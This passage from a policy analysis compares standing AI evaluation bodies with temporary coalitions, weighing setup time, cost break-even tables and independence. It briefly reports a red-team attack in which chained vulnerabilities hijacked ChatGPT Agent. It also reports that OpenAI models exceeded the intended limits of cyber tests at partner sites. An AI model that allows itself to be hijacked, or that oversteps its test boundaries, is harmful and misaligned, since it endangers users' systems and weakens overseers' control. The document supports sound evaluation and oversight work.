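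A lasting relationship also gives testers time to reconsider a first result. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI, which had worked with the company for more than a year, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI studied how the system was built and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's defences made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. A team with only a few days might well have stopped at the first conclusion. However, CAISI found the flaws only after release, and OpenAI has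 an interest in praising voluntary cooperation.

Secure facilities are also becoming more important. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cyber tests at two outside partners. It attributed the incidents to the test settings, the controls and the models' growing abilities. A coalition that assembles a test network in a hurry seems more likely to leave gaps in its settings or controls. However, AISI's accident that summer happened in a permanent laboratory, so a permanent host also has to keep improving its security.

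### What a coalition can do sooner or better

A coalition can start without a law, an office or a budget vote. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack less than two months after it happened. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that the international institutions it proposes might take years or decades to build.

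Coalitions can also choose people for each problem. Testing a model on virus research requires different experts from testing whether it evades monitoring, and a host that employed both groups all year might have little work for one of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that any single organisation can produce a comprehensive set of tests while the science is so uncertain, so they want some of the evaluators' work to overlap.

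A coalition can also end when its work is done. After the national institutes finished their pilot on school maths, they had no school maths department to defend. A permanent body has staff to employ and a budget to justify, which can keep a programme going after it stops being useful.

### How long it takes to set up

A few dated examples from 2026 show how long new arrangements take. The first two rows concern embedded access, which takes more negotiation than an account for remote model testing.

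| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pledges embedded evaluators, 12 September 2026 | Anthropic announces METR's access, 15 October | 33 |
| OpenAI's chief executive makes a similar pledge, 12 September | OpenAI signs four agreements, 16 November | 65 |
| Trump signs Executive Order 14409, 2 June | White House says the testing framework is complete, 3 August | 62 |
| California's governor signs SB 813, 9 September | Deadline for rules on designating evaluators, 1 January 2028 | 479 |

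METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Two organisations that had never worked together might need much longer than 33 days.

The 65 days at OpenAI run until the agreements were signed, not until evaluators started work. Infobae reported that the scope of METR's second assessment was still under discussion, and The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделями* gave no start date for Apollo's four months. The two companies also made their pledges on the same day and faced the same disputes over secrecy and publication, so the two cases are not independent.

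Suppose a launch is four weeks away and a new coalition needs 33 days to get access. It would get access five days after the launch. To finish a test of 20 business days (28 calendar days) by the release, it would have to start negotiating 61 days ahead, or 93 days ahead if set-up took 65 days. At the current pace of releases, even the faster coalition would have to start around the time the previous model came out. An evaluator with a signed agreement could start testing at once and finish on launch day, though this would leave no time to fix any problems it found.

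Having a signed agreement matters more here than being a permanent institution. CAISI is permanent, but it announced no agreement with Google DeepMind until May 2026. A developer whose launch is a few weeks away should therefore use evaluators who already have contracts and begin arranging a new coalition for the following model.

### How many tests make permanence pay

A standing institution costs money even when it has nothing to test. A coalition avoids that cost but pays for lawyers, security checks and test equipment each time. Suppose a permanent host costs $8 million a year plus $0.5 million for each test. A coalition also spends $0.5 million on running each test, but its set-up costs another $1 million every time. If they carry out n tests a year, their costs in millions of dollars are equal when:

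8 + 0.5n = 1.5n, so n = 8

| Tests a year | Permanent host | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10 million | $6 million |
| 8 | $12 million | $12 million |
| 12 | $14 million | $18 million |
| 24 | $20 million | $36 million |

A developer that released a model every two months would need six tests a year, too few to justify its own permanent host at these prices. Two such developers would need 12, and sharing a permanent host would save them a combined $4 million a year.

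Actual evaluators fall on both sides of the threshold. METR lists six model evaluations between April 2025 and September 2026, or about four a year, although it also does other work that justifies a permanent staff. AISI had averaged about 13 models a year by March 2026.

The break-even point depends heavily on a coalition's setup cost. If the coalition could cut that cost to $0.4 million by reusing its contracts and equipment, a permanent host would need to run 20 tests a year to break even. If vetting and a secure test network raised the cost to $2 million, the host would need only four tests a year.

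This calculation also counts late and timely tests equally. If set-up delays made one in three coalition tests too late for the release decision, each timely test would cost $2.25 million. A permanent host that was always ready would then be cheaper at five or more tests a year. In practice it would not always be ready, but even a modest difference in delays can matter more than the legal fees.

National institutes cost far more than the $8 million in the example. AISI's current budget of £66 million would come to about £5 million per model if it did nothing but test models at its past pace. But much of that money pays for research and advice to government, which a coalition would not provide. The calculation also leaves out the value of comparing a new model with earlier ones and the harm from missing a serious danger.

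Hiring may be a tighter constraint than money. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If evaluators are scarce, a permanent host that keeps them waiting between tests wastes their time as well as their salaries, and a coalition also wastes their time if it has them negotiate contracts.

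### Whether permanent bodies last and stay independent

CAISI's leadership changes and halted publications in 2026 are strong evidence that permanence does not protect an evaluator from politics. Its staff went on testing, so the office did preserve some skills and relationships. But a government that wants to silence evaluators would find it easier to pressure one permanent office than several evaluators with different funders.

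This is one reason Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warn against making government institutes a "single point of failure". They point to pressure on public spending and recommend a market of evaluators with varied funding. Governments could still exert political pressure on a private market by writing its rules, but a budget cut at one institute would no longer stop all the testing.

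Both forms risk capture by developers. A permanent host deals with the same few companies for years and may avoid quarrels with them. A coalition can disband after a harsh report, but its members may still want the next invitation. When Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator's other income from the developer is therefore a better warning sign of capture than the length of its contract.

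Permanent hosts may also keep using outdated methods. Repeating a test lets the host compare this year's model with last year's, which is a good reason to keep the test, perhaps even after most models can pass it. Thurnherr and colleagues add that government agencies tend to avoid risky uses of public money, while private firms can take risks on new methods. A host could limit this problem by giving each test an expiry date and running the old and new versions side by side for one round.

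Coalitions have continuity problems too. When Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, it promised to keep access open for evaluation and safety, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. That exception protected testing from a commercial dispute, but it did not oblige either company to run more tests.

### Which jobs need a permanent host

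The Oxford Martin memo covers who should develop evaluations, but its criteria are also useful for deciding who should host them. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the test, and whether the evaluator has a strong incentive to prevent the harm. Four concern the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily others can check that the test works. Thurnherr and colleagues would first use these criteria to identify who can do the job, then choose among those candidates based on speed and independence.

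The memo works through three examples. It assigns public institutes to test whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because evaluators may need classified information and access to the model's internal workings. Testing how much a model helps novices by explaining public information requires biologists but little secrecy or special access, so the memo recommends funding several outside groups and perhaps requiring developers to build tests as well. It also recommends outside groups for cyber misuse tests that only involve prompting the model, since many people outside government have the skills.

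The incidents of 2026 weaken that last recommendation. Outside groups may still be the best choice to write and run cyber tests, but a model that can attack real systems needs a well-maintained secure environment, which can stay in place when the testers change.

Applied to hosting, the criteria suggest this division:

| Job | Main consideration | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing classified and held-out tests | Secrecy | Permanent host |
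| Negotiating access and keeping past results | Continuity across models | Permanent host |
| Weapons tests with deep access | Secrecy and scale of harm | Permanent public body |
| Trials of how much a model helps novices | Specialist knowledge | Rotating groups |
| Cyber tests | Varied skills, high security | Rotating groups in a permanent facility |
| First test for a newly discovered danger | Urgency | Whoever is quickest |
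| Repeating another group's test | A fresh view | Rotating groups |

The release plan can change which category an evaluation falls into. Anyone can retrain an open model, so testers need to try retraining it before release. A biology trial that would otherwise suit a university may then require a more secure host.

### A permanent host with a changing roster

In a mixed design, a permanent host holds standing contracts and brings in different evaluators for different jobs. Developers already run something similar. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers' safety practices, that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints and final candidates of its o3 model. It listed the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside partners. But OpenAI was the host and chose the evaluators itself.

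An independent host would reduce the number of contracts. If five developers each signed with eight evaluators, they would need 40 agreements. With a host, they would need 13, one for each developer and evaluator. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public institute could negotiate access on behalf of outside groups and temporarily take on their legal liability. Small evaluators would then be under less pressure to accept unfair contracts, and the institute would see what terms developers were asking for.

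The host could run quick screening tests with its own staff and call in specialists when a model needed the slower tests. It could also assign some work by lottery and have a second group repeat a sample of it, as in the Gujarat trial. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose that a consortium find academics to help when the regular evaluators have too much work. The host would have to vet these people in advance, or their help would come after the model launched.

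Keeping a roster ready costs money. If the host in the earlier example paid eight groups $250,000 a year to remain available, its fixed costs would rise by $2 million and its break-even point would rise from eight tests a year to ten. The host would also need enough groups to rotate, which could be a problem under the proposed ban on working inside two developers at once, reported in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. If the ban covered individuals, five developers that each wanted four specialist teams would need 20 separate teams. If it covered whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

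Standing contracts can also preserve bad terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. A host that used the same agreement for all its evaluators would save weeks of negotiation, but it would also give the developer approval over every evaluator's report. The contract should therefore come up for renewal on a fixed date. The old terms should stay in force during negotiations so that a developer cannot use the deadline to cut off access.

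A single host would also attract pressure. Whoever controlled it could choose lenient evaluators or leave strict ones without work, and the roster would make the results look more independent than they were. Publishing the rules for assigning work would help, as would letting evaluators publish their findings without the host's approval.

Rotation also causes problems because new evaluators know less about a developer's systems and often get worse terms. If the roster changed every year, many evaluators would never gain the right to publish freely under rules like Anthropic's. The host's contract should give every evaluator the same publication rights from the first job, with extra review only for specific dangers such as instructions for making a weapon. The host could replace half of each team at a time to preserve knowledge of the developer's systems.
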